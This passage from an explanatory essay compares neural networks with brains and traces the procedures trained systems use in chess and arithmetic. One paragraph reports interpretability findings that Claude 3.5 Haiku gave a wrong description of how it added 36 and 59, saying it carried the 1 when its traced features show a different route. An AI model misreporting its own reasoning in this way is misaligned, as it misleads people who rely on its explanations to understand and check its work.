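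But two systems can go through matching stages in the same order without taking the same steps. The two sorting programs that put 4, 3, 1, 2 in order use different procedures: the list starts with five pairs of numbers in the wrong order, and one program reduces this to 4, then 2, then 0, while the other reduces it to 2, then 1, then 0. Someone who compared the programs only by how well sorted their lists were would still find that their early stages match and their late stages match. A rule-based system that worked out words first and sentences afterwards would also have early and late stages, so the order alone does not rule out such a system.

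The match also covers only part of the process, because a listener has to turn sound into words, whereas a text model receives the words directly. The study used only one podcast in one language, and the nine listeners were all patients.

### Predicting the network from the brain

A network can have a high forward score and still differ greatly from the brain. Suppose a network has three units and a brain has two neurons. One neuron follows unit A, the other follows unit B, and neither responds to what unit C tracks, such as the exact shade of the background. A formula can predict both neurons perfectly by giving C a weight of 0, but no formula can predict C from the neurons. *Reverse predictivity* measures how well brain activity predicts the network's units. In this example, it is perfect for A and B and zero for C.

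Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar measured both directions in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs, faces and planes, against various backgrounds. They also used 300 pictures of the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. Their earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques.

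The preprint *Reverse Predictivity* reports that networks that predicted the monkeys' neurons well explained about half of the variation in those neurons, but the neurons often failed to predict many of the networks' units. When Muzellec and Kar compared one monkey with another, prediction worked equally well in both directions, which shows that the method does not always produce a mismatch when it compares two different visual systems.

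Muzellec and Kar call the units that brain activity predicts well "common" and the others "unique". The common units also predicted behaviour better. In the conference abstract, the best-predicted tenth of units were a closer match than the worst-predicted tenth to how well people and macaques told objects apart. The human data came from 80 participants.

Kar concludes that today's systems solve visual tasks partly with internal strategies that the brain may not use. The word "partly" matters because the network in the example could contain everything the brain does plus something extra. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about minimal networks likewise guarantees a match only for the units that a task needs. To find out whether the network uses its unique units to solve the task, researchers would have to disable them and see what the network can no longer do.

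Some units that seem unique might also have counterparts among unrecorded neurons, since the few hundred recorded sites cover a tiny fraction of the area. The comparison between monkeys shows that a sample of this size is enough to predict another sample from a similar brain, but the sample may still miss some of what the area represents.

The mismatch also depends on how engineers build and train the network. Dodaro (2026), in *CIAN Seminars*, reports from a talk by Muzellec that increasing a network's capacity or optimising it for a single task raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks helped avoid this. A larger network may therefore contain more of what the brain represents, but also more that the brain does not represent.

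Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the asymmetry directly. A network can spread the variation in its activity evenly over many independent patterns or concentrate it in a few. They trained a vision network with a penalty that pushed it to concentrate the variation more, then compared it with recordings from 168 sites in macaques viewing 3,200 pictures. They did not train the network on the recordings.

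With the strongest effect, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%. Kostousov and colleagues also used a combined score that is high only if both directions are:

combined score = 2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse)

The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. With a reverse score of 29%, this implies a forward score of about 33%, so some of the new symmetry came from the network predicting the brain less well. Still, the experiment shows that the asymmetry is not a fixed difference between brains and artificial networks.

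### Sentences with the same words and different meanings

Language models raise a different problem, because a model might predict brain activity just by representing what individual words mean. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) tested this in *When word order matters*. They point to earlier studies in which even untrained transformers predicted brain activity fairly well, and shuffling the words of sentences lowered prediction scores only modestly.

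*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* reports that as language models gain formal linguistic competence, roughly a command of grammar, a difference emerges in how well they predict activity in the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half does most language processing. This is some evidence against the view that the predictions depend only on features that untrained models already have, since it would then be surprising for learning grammar to produce the asymmetry.

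Fodor and colleagues wrote 108 sentences to separate word meaning from sentence structure. They started with six sentences, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and made variations on each. Some variations add, remove or replace a part. Others swap parts, as in "the director brought the equipment to the cameraman", which has the same words but a different meaning. Thirty people read each sentence four times during fMRI scans and occasionally answered a question about what they had read.

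The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs, of which 918 are pairs from the same set. Across all the pairs, every approach that the researchers compared matched the brain to some extent, because most sentences differ in their words. The pairs within a set are the real test. The researchers compared four ways of representing a sentence:

- **Word average:** one vector that averages the vectors of all the words and ignores their order.
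- **Transformers:** sentence vectors from five transformer models, scored separately and then averaged.
- **Graph:** a diagram of the relations between the people, things and actions in the sentence.
- **Role vectors:** a separate vector for each role, such as who acts and what they act on.

The table gives the correlations for pairs within a set, using voxels in the brain's language areas. The last column uses ratings from 502 other people, who judged how similar the sentences in each pair were in meaning:

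| Representation | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role vectors | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers matched the brain recordings better than the word average did, but worse than the two representations that explicitly encode sentence structure. They also represented sentences with swapped roles as more similar than the brain did. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine structure and word meaning into a representation of the whole sentence the way the brain does.

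The ranking is informative, but the correlations are very small. Even the best representation, with a correlation of 0.070, accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in brain activity. The correlation between people's own similarity ratings and brain activity was close to zero. Fodor and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the raters compared sentences directly, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. Even so, a test on which human judgements do not match human brain activity is a weak basis for deciding whether a machine is human-like.

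eLife published reviewers' comments on *When word order matters*, which raise two further problems. Across all the pairs, one of the transformers matched the brain better than anything else did. The representations that spell out structure also matched visual areas most clearly, and their match with other areas shrank when the researchers controlled for visual activity, so some of it may come from what the sentences look like on a screen.

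Fodor and colleagues stress that transformers do represent who did what to whom. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than that of any representation in the table. They also used GPT-4 to work out the roles for the role vectors, so a transformer supplied the information that made those vectors more brain-like. The difference they found concerns a single vector that summarises a sentence, and a model may use role information in its token vectors that this summary mostly leaves out.

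### Whether the brain-like parts do the work

A part of a model can match brain activity without contributing to the answer, like the idle units Grace Lindsay's team found. Researchers therefore check by ablation, which means disabling the part and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did this with attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

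People and 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion weights had to complete eight abstract patterns. In the pattern AAABAAA, for example, the missing eighth item is B, so the answer to "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" is "risk". The models received the patterns as words, while people saw them as rows of icons as the researchers recorded their EEG and tracked their eyes.

Pinier and colleagues gave every attention head three scores:

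1. **Similarity to the brain.** For each of the 28 pairs of patterns, they worked out how different the EEG signals at the front of the head were, just after people's eyes landed on an icon. They did the same for the attention head's output, and compared the two sets of differences.
2. **Importance for the answer.** They scrambled the patterns in a prompt, inserted the attention head's activity from an intact prompt, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
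3. **Representation of the pattern.** They checked whether the attention head's output was similar for the same pattern in English words, German words and symbols, and in different answer formats.

A head's similarity to the brain was almost unrelated to its importance for the answer. The correlation averaged 0.017 and never went above 0.077 in any model. If the brain-like heads were the ones that solve the task, the two measures should rise together. Similarity to the brain correlated somewhat more with representing the pattern, averaging 0.10, but this correlation was negative in some models.

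The researchers then removed heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of heads at random:

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Most important for the answer | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Best at representing the pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Most similar to the brain | 12.8 | 24.5% |

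The bottom row is better compared with random removal than with the top row, because the researchers chose the top row's heads for their effect on the answer. Removing the brain-like heads did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models, so those heads do matter. But they matter far less than one would expect if the EEG had identified the mechanism that produces the answer.

Many of the brain-like heads fell into two groups. One group mostly attends to repeated items, such as the As in AAABAAA, and the other, the "novelty heads", mostly attends to the item that occurs only once, such as the B. People also tended to look at the novel item, and in all 17 models the novelty heads matched human gaze better than chance. Yet removing these heads usually lowered accuracy less than removing heads at random. In the largest Llama model, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5% when the researchers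 removed the 800 heads most like the novelty group, whereas removing 800 random heads typically took it below 50%.

A model can therefore have heads that attend to the same thing as a person without relying on those heads. The match with gaze also has more than one explanation. In five of the eight patterns, the item that occurs only once is also the answer, so people may have looked at it because it stood out or because they had solved the problem.

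Pinier and colleagues point out that they used only one kind of EEG signal, averaged over a group of people. Another signal might pick out more important heads. Removing a head may also have little effect because other heads do the same job. Likewise, some of the recorded brain activity may have nothing to do with how people reach the answer.

Two other studies found a closer connection between how brain-like a model's units are and how useful they are. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by looking for places that respond more to language than to similar material without meaning. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same method to find units in language models. Disabling those units badly impaired the models on language tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). Pinier and colleagues add that these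 units resembled brain activity more than random units did.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained language models to predict brain activity poorly, and this made the models worse at other tasks. If similarity to the brain were just a side effect, removing it should have done little harm.

These findings are compatible with Pinier and colleagues' results. AlKhamissi's team selected units by their response to language, not by their similarity to the brain, so the units may both resemble the brain and matter to the model because they process language. Merlin and Toneva's training changed the models much more broadly than removing a few heads does. A model that loses everything that helps to predict a brain's response to language probably also loses information about language that it needs.

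Some of the information that brains and language models share is useful to the models. This supports convergence, but it is not evidence that the models use the information in the same steps as brains do. Toneva argues in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) for treating models as organisms that researchers can perturb and evolve. This would show more about what the models use than prediction alone does.

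### Guest and Martin's objection

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin described the logical problem in *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks*, which appeared in 2023. They wrote out the reasoning in published studies in formal logic to see whether the conclusions follow. In simplified form, the reasoning they object to is:

1. If a model works as the brain does, its activity will predict the brain's activity.
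2. The model's activity predicts the brain's activity.
3. Therefore, the model works as the brain does.

A model's similarity to brain recordings does not prove that it works by the same mechanism as the brain, because different mechanisms can produce similar results. Logicians call the mistake of inferring a shared mechanism from the similarity *affirming the consequent*. For example, a sundial and a quartz clock can predict each other's readings throughout a sunny day because both track the time, but the sundial casts a shadow and the clock counts the vibrations of a crystal.

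Brains and networks can also match because a third factor shapes both. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell and colleagues (2024) gave captions of pictures to models trained only on text, then used the models to predict human and macaque brain responses to the pictures. The models' scores followed a similar pattern in both species. Macaques do not have language, so the match cannot depend on a shared way of processing it. Conwell and colleagues suggest that the match comes from the structure of the visual world, which is reflected in what people write.

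Even an untrained model may predict brain activity well. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used fMRI scans of eight people who had looked at the same 515 pictures several times. They identified the patterns of activity that recurred reliably when a person saw a picture again, then tested which of these they could recover using other people's brain activity or neural networks. Other people's brain activity recovered nearly all of them. In some cases, a trained network and one with random weights were about equally accurate overall but recovered different patterns, so models with the same score could match brain activity in different ways.

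Researchers can accept Guest and Martin's point about logic and still treat prediction as evidence. Few scientific conclusions follow from the data with certainty. A successful prediction supports a theory to the extent that it would be unlikely if the theory were false.

Suppose that one network in ten shares a mechanism with the brain, and that 90% of those networks pass a certain test. If 60% of the other networks also pass, then out of 100 networks, 9 that share the mechanism pass and so do 54 that don't. A network that passes therefore has a 14% chance of sharing the mechanism. If only 5% of the others pass a stricter test, the chance rises to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why passing a test that nearly every decent network passes is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, similarly treat prediction as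 evidence that a model captures something relevant to how people process language, and ask for causal and other evidence before claims about mechanism.

As with behaviour, a failed match can rule out a shared mechanism more easily than a successful match can establish one. The asymmetry that Muzellec and Kar found is therefore stronger evidence than the many good forward scores before it. But a failed match is evidence against a shared mechanism only if a real brain would pass the same test, and Muzellec and Kar compared monkeys with each other to check this.

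### Holding models to the standard of another brain

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should count as brain-like only if its internal activity differs from a brain's no more than individual brains normally differ from each other.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, worked out how to apply a standard like this. Two people's brains do not match neuron for neuron, so a test that required each unit to match a single neuron would reject even another human brain. But very flexible formulas for translating activity can match areas that do different jobs. They therefore look for the smallest set of formulas that can accurately translate activity between real brains, and use only these to compare a brain with a model, translating from brain to model and from model to brain.

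They first tried this with copies of one artificial network trained from different random starting weights. Since the copies had the same design and task, they should have matched closely, but linear regression matched some of their layers only moderately well. The units' totals matched well, and the mismatch came from the function that units apply to those totals before passing them on. This function can also spoil a loose match in Yamins and Nayebi's proof.

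The researchers solved this by undoing the function, applying a linear formula, and then applying the function again. This predicted the other copies' activity much better, and it distinguished layers better than linear regression did. They report that in mice and people too, formulas that allow for this function can match the same area across individuals and still tell different areas apart. Strict tests can therefore still predict activity accurately.

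A model that passes could stand in for one of the subjects, at least in the recordings, which makes a shared mechanism much more plausible than a high forward score does. But the test still compares activity and would not show which parts of that activity either system relies on, so researchers would need to combine it with experiments like the ones on attention heads.

Teams at Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and elsewhere are now building large models trained on brain data. In The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity in this way will help to explain it. According to the mimicry argument, a good match from these models is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than a good match from the networks of 2014, which were trained only on pictures.

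Using models to control neurons is a harder test than using them only to predict neurons' responses. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), researchers used leading vision models to create images meant to make a monkey's neuron fire at 11 different rates, some far outside its usual range. The models had seemed equally good at predicting the neurons' responses, but their images differed in how well they produced the intended rates.

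## What procedures trained systems use in chess and arithmetic

Comparing a network with a brain is hard partly because nobody knows the brain's procedures either. Chess and arithmetic are easier cases because chess books and school textbooks set out many of the ideas and steps people use. Researchers can look for these inside a trained system and, if they are missing, try to work out what the system does instead.

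Language models learned arithmetic from text that people wrote, so a model that uses a human step could have copied it from that text. The chess program AlphaZero could not have copied its steps from human games because it never saw any.

### How AlphaZero learns chess

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. Its designers gave it the rules of chess, a network architecture, a search procedure and a learning rule, but no games to study and no advice about what makes a position good. By contrast, grandmasters had helped to tune Deep Blue.

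For any position, AlphaZero's network produces a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's outcome for the player to move. *Monte Carlo tree search* then checks these estimates by looking ahead. It follows a line of moves to a new position, gets the network's value for that position, and uses it to update the estimate for every move along the line. It repeats this many times, mostly on moves that the network rated likely or that have turned out well so far.

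Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The search first explores mostly A, but a few moves deeper it reaches a strong reply, and the estimate for A drops. By the end, the search has spent 25% of its visits on A, 70% on B and 5% on C, so AlphaZero will probably play B. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities for this position move towards 25%, 70% and 5%, and its estimate of the position's value moves towards the actual result of the game. The next search therefore starts from better estimates and produces better targets for training.

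AlphaZero starts with random weights, and all its training games are games against itself.

### Human chess ideas in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

They used *linear probes*. A probe is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, fitted to predict some fact about the position, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. The researchers took some of these concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose scoring rules people wrote by hand, and programmed more than a hundred others themselves. They fitted the probes to positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 positions that were not used in the fitting.

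Before the network was trained, the probes generally did badly at every layer. From about 32,000 training steps on, they could predict many of the concepts well, usually by the tenth of the network's 20 layers. The network had therefore learned this information through self-play.

AlphaZero learned piece values similar to the ones people use. Chess books usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the network's evaluation of a position using only how many more pieces of each kind one player has. After about 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights were close to the values in the books.

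Piece value mattered early in AlphaZero's training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Before seeing these results, Kramnik found a similar order when he compared games between successive versions of the system. The weakest version misjudged the value of pieces, and later versions differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king.

These findings are good evidence that the same tasks lead to the same solutions, because AlphaZero had no human games to imitate. A queen is worth more than a pawn because of how the two move, and any system that learns to win will probably have to account for that difference.

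A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Probes could predict Stockfish's score for imbalances between the two sides' pieces from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last one, and the score had almost no influence on the network's evaluation. As AlphaZero grew stronger, probes predicted Stockfish's score for material less accurately from its later layers, and most of the patterns found in those layers remained unexplained.

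Two systems can also use the same concept for different purposes. McGrath and colleagues examined 12 positions in which a probe had rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish did, and in all of them Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's scoring rules don't need to account for this threat, because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so the researchers suggest that its network has to account for the capture before it happens.

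AlphaZero narrowed its choice of first moves as it trained, whereas human players widened theirs over time. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. In recorded human games from before 1800, White nearly always advanced the king's pawn two squares. Measured as entropy, the variety of AlphaZero's first moves fell from 4.32 bits to 2.86, while the variety of people's rose from 0.33 to 1.87. McGrath and colleagues do not know why the two differ. One possible reason is that the human record mostly shows experts, whereas AlphaZero's includes its time as a beginner.

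Separate training runs of AlphaZero also sometimes favored different moves. Many experts consider two of Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, equally good. Two runs gave one reply probabilities of 93% and 89%, while two other runs gave the second reply 89% and 86%. This fits the contravariance principle, because misjudging the value of a queen loses games, but a player can win with either reply.

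### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes for human concepts can find only human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. They represented each idea as a vector in the network's activity and found it in four steps:

1. **Choose positions.** They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which a stronger and a weaker version of the network preferred different moves. Whatever separated the two versions was something that AlphaZero had learned late.
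2. **Find a vector.** They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had rejected. They then looked for a vector, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, that scored the chosen line at least as high at every step.
3. **Test whether it can be taught.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the idea, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
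4. **Test whether it is new.** They kept an idea only if the patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than the patterns from human games could. This removed a further 27.1% of those left.

In the second step, a line is scored by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in the vector and adding the results. For example, if three activations are 2, 5 and 1 on the chosen line and 4, 3 and 1 on a rejected one, the vector (0, 1, 0) gives the lines scores of 5 and 3. The real layers had as many as 16,384 activations.

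The evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something new comes from a comparison with human games that used 17,184 positions. In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, the activity varied in 8,269 independent ways for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, even though the human positions themselves were slightly more varied. An idea therefore counts as "new" if it is less present in human games as the network represents them, even if some player has already thought of it.

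Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four ideas, first solving about four puzzles for each, then studying AlphaZero's lines of play for the same puzzles, and finally solving new ones. Nobody told them what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

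| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were only four players and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The players may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers could have tested this by having other grandmasters study unrelated puzzles, but they made such a comparison only with the early version of AlphaZero. It learned much more from positions involving an idea than from random ones.

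In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and planned to retreat it to the grandmaster's square afterwards. The pawn advance weakened Black's king enough for White to later give up the queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this idea before studying AlphaZero's play and two of four afterwards.

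Strong players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a piece for a lasting advantage. The new part was that AlphaZero combined these ideas in positions where doing so goes against the usual principles. Its knowledge can therefore go beyond what people know and still consist partly of things they can understand. This counts against the idea that a system without human teachers must think in ways people cannot follow.

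The study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is like this, because the researchers threw out nearly every candidate that another network could not learn quickly. Some of the remaining candidates were still hard for people. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying its play, but missed a related move in another puzzle afterwards. In both puzzles, AlphaZero gave more weight to controlling space than to winning back lost material.

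A grandmaster who has learned one of these ideas can choose AlphaZero's move without reaching it in the same way, because the grandmaster still examines far fewer positions. The 2023 preprint suggests that people and AlphaZero play differently partly because they are solving slightly different problems under the same rules. AlphaZero trains against an opponent as strong as itself, and nothing in its training rewards a quick win. People get tired and expect their opponents to make mistakes, so they often simplify a winning position to make it safer.

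### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by examining its *features*, patterns in the model's activity that researchers can often label by what activates them. To label the addition features, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

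Neither path is enough by itself. But if the estimate leaves only the numbers from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only one that ends in 5. Someone who forgot to carry would get 85, which the estimate rules out. So the estimate corrects for the missing carry, although the traced path has no step that adds 1 to the tens.

The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 in text that does not look like arithmetic. In one example, it has to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature is a working part of a general procedure, since a memorised answer to 36 + 59 would not help the model date a journal.

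Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced the answer 95 in the conversation where it claimed to have carried the 1. They found the same features as before, so the model's description of how it got that answer was wrong. If Newell and Simon had built a theory of this model from its own explanation, as they did with people's spoken reports, they would have wrongly concluded that it uses the school method.

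### Adding numbers by adding angles

The two paths do not explain how a model represents a number like 36 in the first place. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied this in three smaller models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They found that the activity for a number *a* closely follows a formula:

activity for *a* = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), and so on for each *T*], where *T* is 2, 5, 10 and 100

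*C* is a table of weights that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to each model. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a clock face with *T* marks. On a clock with 10 marks, 36 and 46 both point to 6. The first entry, *a* itself, is a position on a straight line. They call the whole pattern a helix, the spring-like shape that a point traces when it circles as it moves along a line.

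On a clock, adding numbers means adding angles. For 36 + 59, the four clocks give:

| Marks on the clock | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

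The clock with 100 marks would be enough on its own if a network could read it exactly. But 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on that clock, compared with 36° on the clock with 10 marks, so the clocks with fewer marks make mistakes less likely.

A network does not store the angles themselves, but it could still add them by using a rule from trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

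On the clock with 10 marks, 36 has a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59, while 59 has a cosine of 0.81 and a sine of −0.59. The rule gives −0.66 − 0.35, or about −1, which is the cosine of 180°.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by changing the models' activity. For example, they could take the sum 20 + 59, replace the activity for 20 with what the helix formula gives for 36, and measure how much the model's score for 95 rose. In GPT-J, inserting the real activity for the new number raised the score for the right answer by 8.34 on average, and inserting the helix raised it by 7.21. A general statistical summary with the same number of components raised it by 6.13, and a formula made of powers of *a* raised it by 3.09.

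A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the effect isn't explained by the formula being flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activity hurt its performance about as much as removing all the activity for that number. The other two models also represent numbers on a helix, and in all three the activity just before the answer partly follows a helix for the sum. This last pattern was weaker in Llama 3.1-8B, the best of the three at addition, which got 98% of its answers right.

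In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the network combines two helices into one, so its use of the trigonometric rule remains a guess. The representation alone is not enough to identify the procedure, because other researchers have found small transformers that also place numbers on circles but combine them differently.

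### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue that four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which the paper calls a "bag of heuristics". They argue that the models neither follow a single algorithm nor memorise answers.

Researchers first found the circuit for arithmetic by replacing each component's activity, one at a time, with its activity on a different problem. In Llama 3-8B, this circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve. About 200 units in each later layer, or 1.5% of that layer's units, were enough to produce the answers.

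They then recorded how each of these units responded to different pairs of numbers. One unit was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range, so it helped with 226 − 68, which is 158. They matched 91% of the important units to a recognisable rule. When they disabled the units for one rule, the model lost more accuracy on problems the rule covered than on others.

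A made-up example shows how such rules could add 36 and 59. Each rule gives a point to every answer it allows:

| Rule | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is between 88 and 97 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 6 and a 9 make a sum that ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An even and an odd number make an odd sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 2 | 1 | **3** | 1 |

Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules were already the main source of correct answers early in training, and that they gradually developed into the ones the finished model uses.

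The helix and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same thing. A unit active when the hand of the 10-mark clock is near 5 will look like a rule for sums that end in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's most important units as combinations of clocks and straight lines, which preserved about 75% of the performance that those units supported. The helix would then describe what the units receive, and the rules would describe when they respond. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit both accounts, because one resembles a rule about ranges and the other a 10-mark clock.

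Researchers still disagree about whether one procedure underlies the rules. Nikankin and colleagues think that circular patterns are only part of a more complex mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that adding angles may be one method among several. The models' errors could help settle the question, because a general algorithm should work about equally well for all the numbers it covers, whereas a collection of rules will fail where few of them apply. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied did worse on larger numbers. This is some evidence for separate rules, but it could also mean that the models represent larger numbers less precisely.

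### The order in which information appears

A third study, *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025), fitted probes to each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to trace how it adds. By about layer 14, the probes could detect the form of a sum, such as whether it added a number to itself. Information about carries and the total became available between layers 14 and 19, but the separate digits of the total only became reliably readable after about layer 28. The right answer first became the model's top candidate between layers 23 and 31.

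Yan takes this order as evidence that the model computes its answers instead of retrieving memorized ones. As in the school method, the model has information about carries before it reaches an answer. But a pupil has to finish the ones column before knowing whether the tens column will carry, whereas the probes could read the carries for all three columns almost perfectly by the same layer.

The probe for the total also had an easy task, because it only had to distinguish between ten neighbouring numbers, such as 500 to 509, and so needed little more than the last digit. Being able to read carries from the model's internal state doesn't show that the model ever adds a carried 1. A model that estimated a sum and found its last digit separately might contain the same information.

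### How people add

These procedures look unfamiliar compared with the school method, but people do not always use that method either. They also round and adjust, estimate, or remember a sum they have often seen. Sometimes they combine methods, as when they notice that an answer of 85 is too small and look for a missing carry.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition partly resembles a person's. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as many people have. It also estimates the answer, as people do. Unusually, it estimates the size and finds the last digit at the same time, and needs both to get an answer. A person could learn to add this way, but would more often use an estimate to check an answer they already had.

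The clocks are less familiar, though people do something similar when they work out that six hours after nine o'clock is three o'clock. They probably count on or subtract 12 from 15 rather than multiply cosines. Researchers cannot yet trace what happens in the brain when a person recalls that 6 and 9 make 15, so although they know something about the model's procedure at that level of detail, they have no human procedure to compare it with.

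Some of the difference comes from a human decision about how to split text into tokens, which can change how a model adds. A pupil sees 36 as a 3 and a 6, whereas the Llama 3 models receive every whole number up to 999 as a single token. They therefore have no ones column to start from and have to learn from examples that 36 and 46 have something in common. Another model, Gemma 2 9B, receives each digit separately, so Kantamneni and Tegmark expect it to need extra steps to combine them.

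Claude's procedure is a poor match for the pupil's by the tests for a shared step described earlier. Lowering Claude's estimate by ten should have the same effect as rubbing out the pupil's carried 1, but the estimate represents the size of the whole sum, not whether there is a carry. Claude and the pupil do share the simpler step of getting the last digit from a remembered sum of 6 and 9.

### How much of a computation researchers can trace

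The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku relies on a substitute for part of the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain that single units are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. So they trained a second set of components to reproduce the output of the layers between the attention layers. These components are the features in the traced sum. Only a few are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning.

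The largest substitute that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of the prompts they tried, after they had left out easy ones. To study a particular prompt, they add a correction for every remaining error, which makes the final output match exactly. They warn that the substitute and the original may still work by different mechanisms, in which case the two would then be weakly but not strongly equivalent. To check for this, they change features in the original model and see whether the effects match the substitute's predictions.

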